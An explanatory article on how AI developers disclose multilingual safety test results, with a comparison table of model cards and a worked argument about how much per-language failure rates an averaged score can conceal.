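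Outside researchers have since published some of the missing safety results. *How I Aligned Your Model* includes results for each language. On one set of attack prompts, the original Apertus 8B had an attack success rate of 5.2% in Bengali and 22.1% in Basque.

Aakanksha and colleagues at Cohere published a multilingual safety experiment on Aya 23. They report the number of safety examples, how people and models wrote them, and results for each language. But the results are for versions they trained for the study, so they can't replace a safety report on the models Cohere sells.

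### The disclosures side by side

The last column lists only what is missing from the statement or result in the same row. The developer may have done the work, or published it elsewhere.

| Document | Languages | What the developer reports | Not disclosed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 report | English and seven others | Violations and false refusals in English and other languages; separate safety data for each language | Names of the competing models |
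| Claude Fable 5.1 card, single prompts | Seven, all named | Average rates for harmful and harmless prompts | Rates and number of prompts for each language |
| Claude Fable 5.1 card, conversations | Not stated | Rates of appropriate behaviour by subject | Which languages the simulated users wrote in |
| Claude Fable 5.1 card, training | None named | General types of data and work by crowd workers | Safety data in each language |
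| GPT-6 Astra training summary | English and the EU's official languages, among others | One sentence on the whole training set | Share of each language; safety data |
| GPT-6 Astra safety overview | Not stated with the result | Improvement on both unsafe and harmless requests | Results for each language |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro card | "Multiple languages" | Change from Gemini 3.0 Pro | Which languages, and the failure rate itself |
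| Apertus report | Over 94 in all evaluations | Multilingual tests at each stage of training; the data is public | How many of the 94 were in safety tests |

### What an average over languages can show

An average limits how bad any one language can be, and how tight the limit is depends on the average and on the language's share of the test. If language $L$ supplies a share $w_L$ of the prompts, then:

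$$\text{failure rate}_L \leq \frac{\text{average failure rate}}{w_L}$$

Fable 5.1's failure rate on the API was 5.33% across seven languages. If each language supplied the same number of prompts, the model could have failed on 5.33% of prompts in every language, or on 3% in six of them and 19.3% in the seventh. The average rules out only failure rates above 37.3% in any one language, so a team that serves only Hindi speakers learns little from it about how often the model fails in Hindi.

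On claude.ai, the average failure rate was 0.47%, so no language can have been above 3.3%. That's a fair reason to trust the chat service on these kinds of prompts in all seven languages. But the 3.3% limit depends on the prompts being split equally among the languages. If only 5% of them were in Hindi, the Hindi failure rate could be as high as 9.4%. The split matters unless the average is exactly zero, as it was for Fable 5.1's over-refusal on the API, in which case every language must also be at zero.

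Changes between models have the same problem. Fable 5.1 did 1.67 points worse than Opus 5 on the API. If each language had an equal share of the questions, that could be a small decline in every language or a decline of 11.7 points in just one. Most of the difference came from questions about drugs, but the model could have become worse at those mainly in one language, such as Russian.

Tests by outsiders, such as the recent MultiJail results for the leading models, make a very large hidden gap less likely, at least for simple requests.

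An average across tested languages doesn't limit how badly a model can perform in untested ones. Anthropic's seven-language result, however good, is weak evidence about Yoruba. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures in one setting doesn't establish that the model is reliable in others. This applies just as well to languages.

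Developers could probably publish much more without running new tests. If Anthropic's margin of 0.73 points for Fable 5.1 is an ordinary 95% interval for independent answers, the test covered about 3,600 answers, or roughly 520 per language. That would be enough to report a failure rate for each language with a margin of about 2 points. A customer can reasonably ask for those rates, along with the number of prompts, the over-refusal rate, the share of answers in the user's language, and whether speakers of the language wrote the prompts or someone translated them. If the developer won't provide them, the customer has to run the baseline test on the API with the system prompt its own users will get.
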